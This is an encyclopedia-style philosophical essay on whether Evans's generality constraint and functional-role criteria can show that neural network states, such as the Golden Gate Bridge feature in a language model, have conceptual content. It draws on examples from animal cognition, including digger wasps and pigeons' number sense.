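# Can the generality constraint and functional-role criteria show that neural network states have conceptual content?

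## Background: concepts, their content and the states of a neural network

A mental state has conceptual content when being in that state requires having the concepts needed to say what it represents. Belief is the standard case. To believe that the Golden Gate Bridge is closed, a person needs some way of thinking about the bridge and some idea of what it means for something to be closed. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have argued over which other states are like belief in this respect, considering such cases as a person's visual experiences, an infant's expectations about a moving ball and a bee's stored information about the way to nectar. The debate has recently extended to the learned internal states of neural networks, especially those of language models.

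The usual example of such a state comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a pattern of activity in the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes strong almost only when the input refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic called this pattern a concept in *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public. It may be one, but its correlation with the bridge isn't enough to show that. A smoke alarm also has a state that correlates with one particular thing, and nobody thinks the alarm has the concept of smoke. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the sceptic's version of this point, which is that any system that becomes good at predicting text will end up with internal variables that correlate with whatever the text is about. A variable that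 correlates with the bridge could therefore be a mere sign that someone has mentioned the bridge. The dispute is about what a state needs, beyond correlation, to count as a concept.

### Content and vehicle

A sign that reads "bridge closed" is a piece of painted metal that represents that the bridge is closed. Philosophers call the metal the vehicle and what it represents the content, which is not made of any material. Different vehicles can have the same content. An English speaker and a French speaker can say the same thing in different sentences, and a listener can then believe what they said. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, takes such cases as a main reason for talking about contents. It is the vehicle that has physical effects, as when the metal reflects light or a neuron fires. The content determines the conditions under which the vehicle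 is correct, so the sign is wrong if the bridge is open.

People who study the insides of networks often blur this distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activity, and for something outside it, such as the bridge. This double use confuses two questions. One is which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents bridges and cities or only facts about which words occur together. The other is which internal states carry those contents. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the vehicle, meaning a direction or pattern in a network's activity that responds to a particular property or thing. Finding and naming a feature then leaves open whether it has any content, let alone conceptual content.

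Two contents can also differ even when they concern the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of a belief that one's car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe in terms of particles the state of affairs that makes this belief true, but that would be a bad report of the belief, because the car's owner does not think about it in that way. So even a proof that some pattern in a network concerns the Golden Gate Bridge would not show how the pattern presents the bridge.

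### Concepts and thoughts

A thought, as the term is used here, is something true or false, such as that Ann is bald. A concept contributes the same element to many thoughts, as "bald" does to "Ann is bald" and "Ben is bald". There are two established views of what a concept is. The philosopher Gareth Evans, who introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, held that it is an ability. Most cognitive scientists now hold that it is a mental representation, a physical item in the head that recurs whenever the thinker has another thought about the same thing. The choice affects where to look for concepts in a neural network, because a representation should have a particular location, while an ability might belong to the whole network and have no more specific location.

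A concept of a thing is also different from what a person knows about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this stored information a "conception", which includes facts, typical examples and rough theories. Someone who learns the length of the Golden Gate Bridge improves her conception of the bridge but keeps the same concept.

A state can also sort things into categories without being a concept. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds, but they can do this without any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thinking. The bridge pattern is impressive largely because it sorts well, responding to the bridge across several languages and even in pictures. The case of speech sounds shows that sorting well is not enough to make a state a concept, at least if concepts have to be available for thinking. Some philosophers require less. If it were enough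 to tell bridges from other things and respond suitably, the question of whether the network has concepts would be nearly settled, and almost any animal that represents its surroundings would have concepts too.

### Conceptual and nonconceptual content

The conceptual constraint, as the Stanford entry calls it, links concepts to content by requiring that a report of what someone believes or says use only concepts that person has. Content that is not subject to this constraint is nonconceptual. For example, an infant who crawls towards a blue ball and grasps it apparently sees the blue ball, though she may well have neither the concept of blue nor that of a ball. Theories of early vision also describe states that register "zero-crossings", which are mathematical markers of sharp changes in brightness, though hardly anyone with normal sight has the concept of a zero-crossing. These visual states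 are also isolated from the person's beliefs, and nobody draws inferences from them.

A pattern inside a language model that fails a test for concepts could still have nonconceptual content, since much of what happens inside the model could be like early vision. The pattern could also have no content, if John McDowell is right that we only speak "as if" there were content below the level of the whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view goes against the practice of cognitive scientists.

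*Are there different kinds of content?* (Heck, 2007) distinguishes two readings of "nonconceptual", the content view and the state view. On the content view, perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. For instance, the content of a belief might be a structure with concepts as its parts, while the content of a perception has no such parts. On the state view, both can have the same kind of content, such as the set of possible situations in which the state would be correct, but only the belief requires a person to have the concepts that specify its content.

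The state view has the advantage of simplicity. People seem to believe exactly what they see, which is easy to explain if seeing and believing share their contents. Grzankowski argues that having two kinds of content would undermine the main role of contents, and that a thinker's abilities to use and combine concepts already explain what needs explaining. José Luis Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why belief should require concepts when perception does not, if their contents are alike. Josefa Toribio argues that the two views are equivalent, because a correct report of content has to reflect how the creature takes the world to be, and that depends on the creature's capacities. The Stanford entry, which Bermúdez co-wrote, supports the critics of the state view. The question remains open, but the state view is the more practical starting point for networks, because an experimenter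 can test what a system is able to do but has no comparable way to find out what its contents are built from.

Even on the state view, having a concept is different from using it. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough* gives the analogy of opening a German bank account, which requires an address, though knowing this tells you almost nothing about what a bank account is. Similarly, a state might occur only in creatures that have certain concepts without involving the use of those concepts. A language model might pass every test for having the concept of a bridge while a particular pattern in its early layers only registered the letters of the word.

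### What a network state can be

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes a function of the total to the next layer. During training, an algorithm works through a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the network's errors. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding that such a model only predicts tokens. The goal of training shapes a system but does not fully describe what the system does afterwards.

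"A state of the network" can mean several things:

- **The weights.** They stay the same from one input to the next.
- **An activation.** This is the list of numbers that the units produce while the network processes a particular input, and it changes with every token.
- **A direction in activation space.** If a layer has *n* units, its activation is a list **x** of *n* numbers, which fixes a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction **d** is another such list, scaled to length one. The sum *d*₁*x*₁ + *d*₂*x*₂ + … + *d*ₙ*x*ₙ measures how far the activation lies along it.
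- **A mechanism.** This is a set of parts, often spread over many layers, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers call it a circuit.

The bridge feature is a direction. A good deal of evidence supports the working hypothesis that networks encode properties and things as directions. Single units are usually poor substitutes for these directions. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of the features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet with every unit in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the sampled features, no unit's activity correlated with the feature's above 0.3.

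Using a concept corresponds fairly well to a network's activations, and having a concept to its weights. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a feature becomes visible in a model's activations, while the weights that dispose the model to produce those activations are permanent. A philosopher who thinks of concepts as representations will look for a direction in the model's activations, whereas one who thinks of them as abilities has more reason to look at mechanisms.

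Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given the text "The Golden Gate Bridge is", a transformer splits it into tokens and gives each token a list of numbers. The list for "Bridge" starts out the same in every sentence, apart from information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a long series of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to those the model calculates to be more relevant. The list for "Bridge" thus picks up information from "Golden Gate" and comes to stand for that particular bridge. The second part processes each token's list separately and adds its result to that list. After the last block, the model uses the list for the last token, "is", to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a likely one, such as "closed",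 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic ways of finding out how an activation relates to a property such as grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has got the number right, despite the singular noun next to the verb. The first way is to test whether the activations carry information about number by training a probe, a small classifier that receives the activations for many sentences, each labeled singular or plural, and learns to tell the two apart. If the probe then does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information.

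The model may still not use the information its activations carry. Researchers can test whether it does by intervening on the activations and observing whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, after which the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Templeton and colleagues instead amplified the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

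A probe and an intervention together can show that a state carries information and that the model relies on it. But a state has content only if it can misrepresent, and these methods do not show that it can. Millière and Buckner say that showing this requires a theory of what the state is supposed to respond to.

### What a test is for

*Varieties of the generality constraint* (Clapp and Duhau, 2011) distinguishes different ways philosophers have used Evans's requirement that thinkers be able to recombine their concepts. Evans and Christopher Peacocke used it as a constraint on theories of human thought. They assumed that people can recombine their concepts, at least under good conditions, and required any theory of thought to explain how. Used this way, the requirement can count against a theory, but it can't determine whether a bee or a language model has concepts.

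Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp turned the requirement into a condition that a creature must meet to have concepts, though they disagree about how strict it should be. If the condition is necessary, a creature that fails it has no concepts, but one that passes may still lack something else that concepts require. Meeting a sufficient condition would show that a creature has concepts, though failing it would not show that the creature lacks them. Recombination alone is doubtful as a sufficient condition, because a ten-line program can print every pairing from a list of names and a list of adjectives, and hardly anyone would say that the program thinks that Ann is bald.

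Experiments on networks are easy to misread. A model's failure on new combinations of familiar words counts against its having concepts only if concepts require the ability to recombine them, and only if the failure reflects the model's abilities rather than some accident of the task. Success removes this objection, but the model may still lack the concepts if having them requires something more.

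Tests of recombination check whether the abilities used in one thought can also be used in others. For example, someone who can think that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel is open should also be able to think that the bridge is open and that the tunnel is closed.

Under functional-role criteria, whether a state has conceptual content depends on what it does in its system, particularly which inferences it enters into and which psychological generalisations are true of it. By this standard, the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet is a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge only if it plays the same role in the model that a thought about the bridge plays in a person, for example by leading from "the bridge is closed" to "traffic will have to go another way".

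## What the generality constraint requires

Gareth Evans stated the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He wrote that someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* the thinker has a conception of. This statement varies only the property, but in a footnote Evans also varied the individual. He described the thought that *a* is *F* as the point where two series of thoughts cross. One attributes *F* to different individuals (*a* is *F*, *b* is *F*, *c* is *F*), and the other attributes different properties to *a* (*a* is *F*, *a* is *G*, *a* is *H*).

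Under the generality constraint, a person who can think that Ann is bald must also be able to think that anyone else she can think about is bald, and to think of Ann anything she can think of other people. She only needs to be able to entertain these thoughts, not believe them, as when she wonders whether Ben is bald or understands someone who denies it.

Grzankowski gives a formal version that he credits to the philosopher Imogen Dickie. Slightly simplified, it supposes that a thinker can think that *a* is *F*, and it has two clauses:

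1. For every individual *b* that she can think about, she can think that *b* is *F*.
2. For every property *G* that she can think of, she can think that *a* is *G*.

Together these clauses imply that, for every individual *x* and every property *P* the thinker can think of, she can think that *x* is *P*. Neither clause implies this alone. If *b* is any such individual and *G* any such property, then by clause 1 she can think that *b* is *F*. Clause 2 applies to this new thought as well, so she can also think that *b* is *G*.

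Clapp and Duhau point out that the letters in the constraint have to stand for the thinker's ways of representing objects and properties, although Evans wrote as if they stood for the objects and properties themselves. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star has two ways of thinking about Venus, and the constraint applies to each separately.

### Which gaps count against which concept

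Suppose an investigator has found out which of sixteen thoughts a thinker can have. A dash means she can't have the thought at all, which is different from thinking it's false.

| | bald | tall | hungry | asleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | – | – |
| Carl | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Dora | – | yes | – | – |

The column for "asleep" is empty except at the top, which suggests that the thinker lacks the concept of being asleep. The state that looked like the thought that Ann is asleep may only be a reaction to Ann's lying still, with no separate element that means *asleep*. The row for Dora similarly casts doubt on whether the thinker has the concept of Dora. The thinker can apply "tall" to everyone, so the concept of tallness isn't in doubt.

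The gap at "Ben is hungry" is harder to interpret. On a strict reading of the constraint, the thinker must lack either the concept of Ben or the concept of hunger, but she uses each in two other thoughts. The more natural explanation is that something is interfering with this one combination. Grzankowski gives the examples of a blow to the head and a thought too traumatic to form, and he sets both aside because the constraint concerns idealised thinkers. Evans similarly conceded that the constraint may be an ideal to which people's actual thoughts conform only approximately. An isolated gap is therefore weak evidence that the thinker lacks a concept, though a nearly empty row or column is strong evidence.

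Evans also gave an example of a system that isn't even approximately general. The brain system that locates sounds has to use the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Evans allowed that it may represent both, but nobody expects it to be able to represent the speed of light, or the distance between anything else. It can't form these combinations because it has no element for speed that it could apply to something new, not because an injury blocks them. For Evans, this was a reason to deny that the system's states are thoughts.

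### Evans's reasons

The constraint would be of little interest if Evans had only noticed that people can usually recombine their ideas. He thought that it followed from what having a thought involves. His reasoning, as it emerges from Lievers, in *The Structure of Thoughts*, and Openshaw (2018), in *Singular Representation*, runs roughly like this:

1. To have a thought, a person must know what it would be for the thought to be true.
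2. With a thought such as that Ann is bald, she gets this knowledge from two other pieces of knowledge. One is her knowledge of who Ann is, which Evans called an Idea of an object. The other is her knowledge of what it is for something to be bald, which is her concept of baldness.
3. Knowing what it is for something to be bald is knowing this for any object, and not only for Ann.
4. Someone who has this concept and also has an Idea of Ben therefore has all she needs to know what it would be for Ben to be bald.
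5. So she can think that Ben is bald.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps. To support the second, Evans said that a person's thought that Ann is bald and her thought that Ann is tall have a common partial explanation, because she has to be in the same state to have either one. He preferred to describe this structure in terms of abilities. He took a thought to be several conceptual abilities working together, and he said it didn't have to consist of several items strung together in the head.

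The third step depends on Evans's theory of what it takes to think about an object. He held that a thinker must be able to distinguish the object from everything else. He used the term "fundamental ground of difference" for the basic fact that makes an object different from others of its kind. For a number, this is its place in the number series, and for a material object, it is its location at a time. Having the concept of baldness then means knowing what it would be for "the person at place *p* at time *t* is bald" to be true, for any *p* and *t*.

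People seldom think of each other by coordinates, so Evans needed to connect these basic ways of thinking to ordinary ones. A thinker who looks at someone and thinks "that woman is bald" must know what it would be for that woman to be the person at *p* at *t*. She also knows what it would be for the person at *p* at *t* to be bald. From these she knows what it would be for that woman to be bald. The same applies to any other property she has a concept of, and this is how the constraint follows from the theory.

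Much of this is open to challenge. Christopher Peacocke objected that it relies on a questionable theory of identity, and it does seem too much to ask that everyone who thinks about Ann know what ultimately distinguishes one person from another. Lievers asks why an argument about thoughts in general should be based on thoughts about objects. The argument may also be circular. Evans introduced the second step with the words "With the Generality Constraint in mind", so that step can't independently support the constraint. The support has to come from his account of Ideas and concepts. Openshaw complains that Evans didn't say much about what it means to know what it would be for a thought to be true. Evans did insist that this knowledge is a capacity, and that having it is shown by what a person can or can't do.

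Peacocke argued for the same conclusion without using fundamental grounds of difference. On his account, to have a concept is to know what it takes for something to be what the concept refers to or applies to. A thinker who can think that Ann is bald must know what it takes for someone to be Ann and what it takes for something to be bald, and must also understand what combining the two concepts in this way amounts to. If she also has a concept of Ben, she knows what it would be for Ben to be bald, because she already has the concept of baldness and understands that way of combining concepts. The argument works equally well for numbers, atoms and moments in time. Lievers finds it too abstract, because it doesn't explain how anyone comes to know what a concept refers to, and because the connection between thinking and perceiving is only an afterthought in it.

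Peacocke's version brings out the ability to combine concepts, which is easy to overlook. Grzankowski observes that a thinker might be related to the contents that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G*, and still have no way of getting to the content that *b* is *F*. The fact that these contents have parts doesn't help her unless she can recombine them. He adds that the generality doesn't have to come from the individual concepts, since a general ability to combine concepts would be enough. If so, a creature that can't recombine anything might lack this one ability rather than a whole stock of concepts, and an experimenter who saw only the missing combinations couldn't tell which.

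Both arguments assume that a thinker who knows what it is for Ann to be bald knows what it is for any object to be bald. But suppose a child knows what it is for people and dogs to be bald and has no idea what it would be for a tyre or a mountain to be bald. She still seems to have some concept of baldness. In 2010 Dickie objected to two arguments for the strong version of the constraint and gave a new argument for a weaker one. She still treats the connection as necessary, but anyone who can think that *a* is *F* need only be able to think that a reasonable range of other things are *F* and that *a* has a reasonable range of other properties. Under the weaker version, the gap in the grid at "Ben is hungry" is acceptable, but the column for "asleep" still fails, since a range of one person is hardly reasonable. The weaker version doesn't specify how large the range must be, so a tester who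 adopts it has to decide.

### Is it possible to think that Caesar is a prime number?

Evans also limited the constraint in a footnote, adding the proviso that the predicate must be categorically appropriate to the subject. So someone who can think that two is prime and that Caesar is bald need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. The idea goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake". He argued that "Saturday is in bed" is absurd, while "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, because Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories.

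Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that the constraint needs no such limit, because "Caesar is a prime number" expresses a thought that a competent thinker can grasp and ought to be able to grasp. Her main reason is that such sentences often have a substantial inferential role. If Caesar is a prime number, then some Roman general is a number, and he is divisible by three only if he is three. People rely on these inferences when they interpret such a sentence as a metaphor. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence with an inferential role also has truth conditions, and this one is presumably false.

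The argument from metaphor is stronger than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* reports Camp's point that many metaphors are not category mistakes. "Anchorage is a cold city" is literally true, and it also works as a metaphorical remark about the people there. Someone who thinks that category mistakes have no literal meaning must therefore either explain all metaphors without using literal meaning, even where it would help, or give one explanation for metaphors that are category mistakes and another for the rest.

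Opponents of Camp's view have a reply to her point about inference. Ion (2018) claims in *Structured Propositions, Unity, and the Sense-Nonsense Distinction* that there is no state of affairs, not even an impossible one, for "Caesar is prime" to represent. He contrasts it with the statement that his jacket is completely blue and completely green, which represents something even though it could never be true. Ion accepts that a nonsensical sentence can work in somebody's mind much as a meaningful one does. The person may draw conclusions from it, or improve on it by imagining a story in which it makes sense, even though it has no content.

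If this reply is right that a state can play the part of a thought in someone's reasoning and still have no content, then no test of inferential role is enough to establish that a state has content. Some people who tie meaning to inferential role agree with Ion that category mistakes are meaningless but disagree about the role they play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these people might hold that category mistakes are meaningless because they play no role in thinking. Camp draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of theory, and the inferences about Caesar suggest that she is right about how people use the sentence.

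The encyclopedia also gives an argument about composition that is close to Evans's own. Suppose a theory of meaning assigns the number two to "two" and a certain desk to "Desky", and assigns each of the predicates "is green" and "is prime" a function from objects to truth values. A simple rule then yields the meanings of "Desky is green" and "two is prime". The same rule also yields a meaning for "two is green", though it wasn't designed to. The theory would need an additional restriction to exclude such odd sentences. Defenders of the nonsense view can reply that not every grammatical combination of meaningful words has to have a meaning, but they still have to explain which ones do. Moreover, "John said that the number two is green" is a perfectly good report. If nobody could say or think that the number two is green, it would be hard to explain what John is supposed to have said.

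These arguments favour Camp, and Quine had already dismissed the view that category mistakes are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". But the dispute is still open, and it affects how to test whether a thinker meets the constraint. If Camp is right, every cell of the grid counts, including "Caesar is prime", and a thinker's inability to do anything with that thought needs explaining. If Ion is right, that cell doesn't exist, so a thinker's failure or apparent success in filling it isn't evidence either way. Other philosophers hold that category mistakes have content but are neither true nor false. On their view the cell exists, but Evans could hardly have required anyone to fill it, since he thought that having a thought meant knowing what it would be for it to be true.

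Anyone who restricts the constraint must also say where the categories end, and categories can be very narrow. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and according to the encyclopedia, using the first of dates or the second of gloves is a category mistake. With such narrow categories, a restricted constraint could excuse almost any gap in the combinations a thinker can make. It would excuse every gap if the tester inferred the thinker's categories from the combinations she fails to make. A restriction is harmless only if the tester has fixed it in advance, on grounds other than those failures.

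### What the constraint leaves open

Anyone who uses the constraint must settle several things besides categories. Clapp and Duhau argue that Evans's statement is better understood as a template than as a definite principle. Simplified, the template is that anyone who has the right sort of *ability* to *entertain* one representation can also entertain the right number of its relevant *substitution instances*, which are the representations produced by replacing one of its parts. Each italicized term can be interpreted in a way that is easy to satisfy or in a way that is hard to satisfy.

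"Ability" might mean that the thinker would have the thought in ordinary circumstances, or only that she would have it if her memory and attention were unlimited. The second reading resembles the way linguists credit a speaker with a competence that tiredness can hide.

On the easiest reading, "entertaining" requires only recognising that a sentence is grammatical. A much more demanding reading requires knowing what would make the sentence true. Clapp and Duhau compare "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". Every speaker of English can tell that the second sentence is grammatical, but few could say what would make it true. Ordinary adults therefore fail the constraint on the more demanding reading, as Charles Travis argued in 1994.

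A tester who uses substitution has to decide which replacements are relevant and how many of them the thinker must manage. These decisions depend on each other. If the thinker must manage every relevant replacement, the requirement is easier to meet when fewer count as relevant, so there is pressure to exclude the odd ones. There is no reason to exclude any if she must manage only one, because a longer list then makes the requirement easier to meet.

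If every choice in interpreting the generality constraint is strict, nobody satisfies it, and if every choice is lenient, hardly anything could fail it. Clapp and Duhau conclude that a version becomes less plausible as it becomes more significant. It is also easy to switch versions in the middle of an argument, as they accuse Jerry Fodor of doing when he argued that human thought is systematic and that the meaning of a thought must therefore depend on the meanings of its parts. The claim that thought is systematic is plausible if grasping a thought takes only a feel for grammar, but the conclusion about meaning follows only if grasping a thought involves its truth conditions.

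Another choice, which may matter most for creatures unlike us, is to apply the schema to a particular system of representation with its own grammar. A missing combination is then a failure only if that grammar allows it. Clapp and Duhau illustrate this with two ways of naming the squares of a two-by-two grid. In the first, each name is an ordered pair of numbers, so ⟨1,2⟩ and ⟨2,1⟩ name different squares. In the second, each name is a letter and a number, and their order makes no difference. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether users of the second system can name a different square by switching the order. Clapp and Duhau similarly defend animals, such as bees, that may have two separate systems for representing space.

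This defence can make the constraint too easy to satisfy. A creature whose thoughts were each a single signal with no parts, like entries in a phrase book, would satisfy it automatically, because its "grammar" would be a list of signals with nothing to substitute. To avoid this, an investigator has to use our own description of the creature's thoughts to decide which subjects and predicates it should be able to recombine. The phrase-book creature then fails as it should, because we credit it with thinking that Ann is bald and that Ben is tall, and find that it can't think that Ben is bald. But our description may credit it with a thought about Ben that it never had. An investigator who reports a failure therefore needs some independent reason to believe that the creature represents Ben and baldness at all.

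### Generality and systematicity

Psychologists and philosophers often use "systematicity" as another name for generality, and the two are easy to confuse because the same examples illustrate both. Fodor used the term for an observed fact about minds that he wanted to explain. We don't come across people who can think that Mary loves John but can't think that John loves Mary. Evans's constraint, by contrast, is a claim about what it takes to have such thoughts.

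Fodor and defenders of the constraint would treat an exception differently. Suppose somebody can think that Mary loves John but can't think that John loves Mary. Fodor would count her as a counterexample to a generalisation about minds, and enough such people would refute it. A defender of the constraint would say that no such counterexample is possible, because she doesn't really have the thought that Mary loves John, whatever she may say. According to Martínez-Manrique in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, Andy Clark took this view of systematicity itself. Clark held that there could be organisms whose mental states don't connect in this way, but that those states wouldn't be thoughts.

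Systematicity and the generality constraint also differ in which combinations they cover. In the well-known version of systematicity that Fodor developed with Zenon Pylyshyn, the related sentences are all built from the same words. "John loves the girl" goes with "the girl loves John" and "John loves John", but not with "Sam loves the girl". By this standard "Sally smokes" is related to no other sentence, since its words form no other sentence. The generality constraint connects "Sally smokes" with every other thought the person can have about Sally and every other thought they can have about smoking. An experiment that only exchanges subject and object therefore tests less than Evans's constraint requires.

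Both of these differ from productivity, the capacity to have infinitely many thoughts. A thinker with four names, four predicates and no way of building longer thoughts could have all sixteen thoughts in the grid above, but no others.

### Does the constraint dictate how a mind is built?

If the constraint is a condition on having concepts, it might also be read as a requirement on the machinery a creature needs to have them. Daniel Weiskopf proposed in 2010 that the constraint limits the architecture of any creature with concepts, because nothing is a concept unless it belongs to a system of representations that can combine with each other in the way the constraint describes.

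Martínez-Manrique objects that Evans's sentence is about when to *credit* someone with a thought. We may not credit a creature with the beliefs that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* while refusing to consider it a possible believer that *a* is *G*. To draw a conclusion about architecture, we must also assume that the parts of a belief, as we report it, match parts of some structure inside the creature. Martínez-Manrique thinks this assumption is sometimes false. A jay remembers where it has hidden food, and it is useful to describe the bird as believing that there is food at a certain place. But the jay may have one representation for food and another for the place without joining them into a structure that means *there is food there*.

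The generality constraint doesn't require sentences in the head. Evans framed it in terms of abilities and left open what realises them. Tim van Gelder's distinction between two kinds of composition, which Martínez-Manrique discusses, helps illustrate this. A written sentence contains its words as separate pieces. A system could instead reliably produce a complex state from its elements and recover them afterwards, even though the state doesn't contain them as separate pieces.

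Even so, Evans's reasons do place some demand on a thinker's internal states. Besides wanting the thinker to have all the thoughts on the grid, he wanted a single state to help explain every thought in a row, and another to help explain every thought in a column. A device with sixteen unconnected mechanisms, one for each cell, could fill the grid without meeting this demand. A list of the thoughts it can produce wouldn't distinguish it from a person, but the effects of damage might. A person who lost her concept of baldness would lose the whole column at once, whereas a single fault in the device would remove "Ann is bald" and leave "Ben is bald" intact.

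## Animals and the number sense: testing the constraint on hard cases

Some animals may be built like the device with sixteen unconnected mechanisms. Grzankowski mentions a creature that Martin Davies imagined in 1992. It has a detector for a hawk diving on a beetle but none for a beetle diving on a hawk.

We describe the detector's state with the concepts *hawk*, *diving on* and *beetle*, and a person who believed that a hawk was diving on a beetle would need all three. But nothing in the creature seems to correspond to them separately. If the detector responds to the scene as a whole, no part of its state can recur when the hawk sits in a tree or the beetle crawls under a leaf. "A big thing is falling on a small thing" would describe the state equally well, and "now is the time to hide" might too. These descriptions use different concepts, and nothing about the creature favours one description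 over the others, so it seems wrong to credit the creature with the concepts in any of them.

The missing reversal wouldn't show this by itself. If the creature could also represent a hawk chasing a mouse, a hawk asleep and an owl diving on a beetle, we would have good reason to say that it has concepts of hawks and beetles but can't form one thought it would never need. The example is convincing only if the detector's state has no parts that the creature uses elsewhere.

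In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers (2009) discusses a real animal that resembles Davies's creature. The female Australian digger wasp builds a tower with a bell on top over the burrow where she lays her eggs. She measures the tower with her body and begins the bell when the tower is three body lengths high. This raises the question of whether she has the concept *three body lengths*.

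The results of interfering with her work suggest that she doesn't. *On Being Simple Minded* (Carruthers, 2004) reports that if the tower gets buried while she is building it, she keeps on building. If it gets buried after she has started on the bell, she doesn't notice, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless. If there is a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds another tower and bell on top of the hole. Her measurement ends one stage of the work and starts the next, but she can't use it even to check the same tower a little later.

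### Numbers that are too close to tell apart

States that recombine widely but not completely are harder to classify. Many animals can estimate numbers without counting, as people do when they glance at a crowd. Psychologists call the states involved analogue magnitude states, because they represent a number by an internal quantity that grows with it, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature.

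These estimates obey Weber's law, under which how easily an animal can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Two items are easier to tell from four than seven are from nine, although both pairs differ by two. In *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained pigeons to match a display to an earlier one with the same number of items, and found that the birds represented small numbers more precisely than large ones.

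In a common model of the number sense, the internal signal for a number *n* varies from one occasion to the next. Its average is *n* and its standard deviation is *wn*, where *w* is a constant for each animal. The probability that the animal correctly judges *n* to be smaller than *m* is then

Φ( (*m* − *n*) / (*w*√(*n*² + *m*²)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. Doubling both numbers leaves the probability unchanged, as Weber's law requires. Suppose that *w* is 0.15 for some pigeon, and that an experimenter counts the pigeon as able to tell two numbers apart if it is right at least 75 per cent of the time.

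| Numbers compared | Larger exceeds smaller by | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 25% | 85% |
| 44 and 55 | 25% | 85% |
| 40 and 55 | 38% | 93% |
| 44 and 50 | 14% | 73% |

By this standard, the pigeon can represent that 40 is fewer than 50 and that 44 is fewer than 55. The generality constraint implies that it should also be able to think the two thoughts formed by swapping the subjects. It can represent that 40 is fewer than 55, but not that 44 is fewer than 50.

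Beck (2011) argues in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, a talk later published in *Mind* (2012), that mental states which fail to recombine in this way have nonconceptual content. He also concludes that nonconceptual content occurs in cognition as well as in perception. This is plausible for number, since pigeons can compare a fixed number with what remains after a subtraction, which requires more than perception. Finally, he concludes that whether a state has nonconceptual content is largely an empirical question that depends on the structure of the underlying neural representations.

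A critic could resist the argument by comparing the pigeon to a person who can't form a particular thought because of a blow to the head. The pigeon would then have the ability to think that 44 is fewer than 50, but noise would prevent it from using that ability. Beck's emphasis on neural structure suggests the reply that the noise is part of how an analogue system represents numbers, so better attention or a longer memory wouldn't remove it. A pigeon without this limit would have a different kind of representation.

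Another objection is that the pigeon may be able to entertain the thought without being able to tell whether it is true, as people do when they wonder whether the number of stars is even. But a person can put the question into words, and it is hard to think of anything a pigeon could do to show that it was entertaining the thought that 44 is fewer than 50.

A further problem is that the experimenter chose the cutoff of 75 per cent. In the table, the pigeon is right about 44 and 50 in 73 per cent of cases, which is below the cutoff but far better than guessing. Even with 49 and 50, the model predicts that it will be right slightly more than half the time. The pigeon's ability to have the thought seems to weaken gradually as the numbers get closer, with no point at which it disappears. Beck could reply that this gradual decline is itself a sign that the pigeon isn't using concepts, because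 a person who understands numerals can think that 49 is fewer than 50 as well as she can think that 10 is. That seems right, but it relies more on a contrast with human arithmetic than on a missing combination.

Some critics accept that pigeons probably lack concepts of numbers but suggest that they have "numerical-ish" concepts of rough amounts, which could satisfy the constraint. The pigeon would then have no concept of 44 or of 50, so it wouldn't be missing a combination of them. But the rough concepts can't divide the numbers into separate groups. The pigeon in the example can tell 40 from 50, but not 40 from 44 or 44 from 50. If it had the same concept for any two numbers it couldn't tell apart, it would have one concept for all three. The rough concepts would therefore have to overlap, and a tester would need to know which ones the pigeon has before looking for gaps. This makes it harder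 to show that the pigeon fails the constraint, but it doesn't establish that the constraint is met.

Beck defended his argument in a follow-up paper, *Analogue Magnitudes, the Generality Constraint, and Nonconceptual Thought* (*Mind*, 2014). He later argued in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* (2023) that when people perceive magnitudes, the contents are often analogue partly because the vehicles are. His argument about recombination doesn't need a claim this strong. Someone who holds the state view, on which perceptions and beliefs can share a kind of content, could accept everything Beck has found about the pigeon and conclude only that its states don't involve concepts.

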